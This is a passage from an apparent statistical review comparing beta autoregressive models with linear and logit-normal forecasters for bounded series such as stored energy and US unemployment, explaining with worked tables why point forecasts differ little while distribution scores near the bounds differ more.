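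It is hard to find a study from 2025 or 2026 that scores the full forecast distribution of a beta autoregression or compares the model with modern machine-learning forecasters. The closest available comparison is with KCDE, which matched or beat the beta model in most of the flu tests. Machine learning may have less of an advantage on a single series such as stored energy, with about 200 monthly values, than on thousands of related series, but only a direct comparison could show this.

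### Why point forecasts differ so little

The similar point errors have a simple explanation. With a logit link, the next mean is a curved function of the last value, but the curve is almost straight over most of the unit interval. The Bayesian βAR(1) model of stored energy by Grande and colleagues has α = 0.23 and φ_1 = 0.65. A straight line that agrees with it at 0.30 and 0.90 gives these forecasts:

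| Last value | βAR(1) forecast | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| 0.50 | 0.557 | 0.560 |
| 0.70 | 0.686 | 0.700 |
| 0.90 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 0.98 | 0.940 | 0.896 |

Between 0.30 and 0.90, the two functions never differ by much more than 0.01. Outcomes vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so using the wrong function in that range would raise the root mean squared error by less than 1%. At 0.98, the difference is 0.044, about 60% of the forecast's standard deviation of 0.072. So even if the beta model is correct, its advantage in point forecasts comes from a few months and almost vanishes when averaged over all months.

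If a series rarely comes near 0 or 1, beta and ARIMA models will probably have nearly equal point forecast errors. Other choices, such as the lags or the treatment of seasons, will usually matter more than the choice between the two models.

### How the bounds, precision and horizon affect the distribution

The distribution scores can differ much more. Suppose that outcomes really follow a beta distribution with precision 20, and that every model knows the correct mean. (For the logit-normal model, this means the correct mean and variance of the logit.) The average log score of the beta forecast is then lower than those of the other models by these amounts:

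| Mean | Advantage over a Gaussian with σ = 0.104 | Advantage over the best logit-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

In the middle of the range, no realistic number of forecasts could distinguish the beta, logit-normal and linear Gaussian models. At 0.95, the beta density at the outcome is typically about twice the Gaussian density. The logit-normal distribution is much closer to the beta than the Gaussian is, so choosing between the beta and logit-normal models matters less than replacing the linear model.

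The last column assumes that the variance of the logit is correct at each mean, but a logit-ARIMA model has only one variance. If a forecaster sets it to the correct value for a mean of 0.80 and uses it at 0.95, the beta model's advantage there grows from 0.08 to 1.2, and the logit model does worse than the linear one. The ranking would be different if the logits had constant variance. How the variance changes with the mean matters more than small differences in shape, and it has to be determined from the data.

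The higher the precision, the more standard deviations separate the forecast from the bounds. Grillenzoni's beta model for US unemployment from 1949 to 2019 has a precision of 16,455. At a rate of 4%, the standard deviation one month ahead is then 0.0015, so zero is 26 standard deviations away and the beta density is practically Gaussian. The beta model can still improve on the linear model because its variance changes with the rate. Its standard deviation rises to 0.0023 at a rate of 10%, while the linear model's is 0.0018 at every rate. If the beta variance is correct, this improves the log score by about 0.02 at 4% and 0.08 at 10%. Grillenzoni's results don't rule out this gain, because percentage errors of point forecasts can't detect it.

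At longer horizons, the choice between beta and Gaussian models tends to matter less for point forecasts and more for forecast distributions. Point forecasts from stationary models return to a long-run level, so they become more alike unless those levels differ, as they did in Scher's test. Forecast distributions spread out and reach the bounds even when the series starts far from them. For stored energy with an expected level of 0.70 and a precision of 20, the beta advantage over the Gaussian with σ = 0.104 is 0.02 one month ahead. In the very long run, the forecast distribution approaches the distribution of the series itself. Grillenzoni fitted a beta density with shapes 3.10 and 1.29 to the stored-energy values. If that density is correct, its advantage over a Gaussian with the same mean and variance is 0.13.
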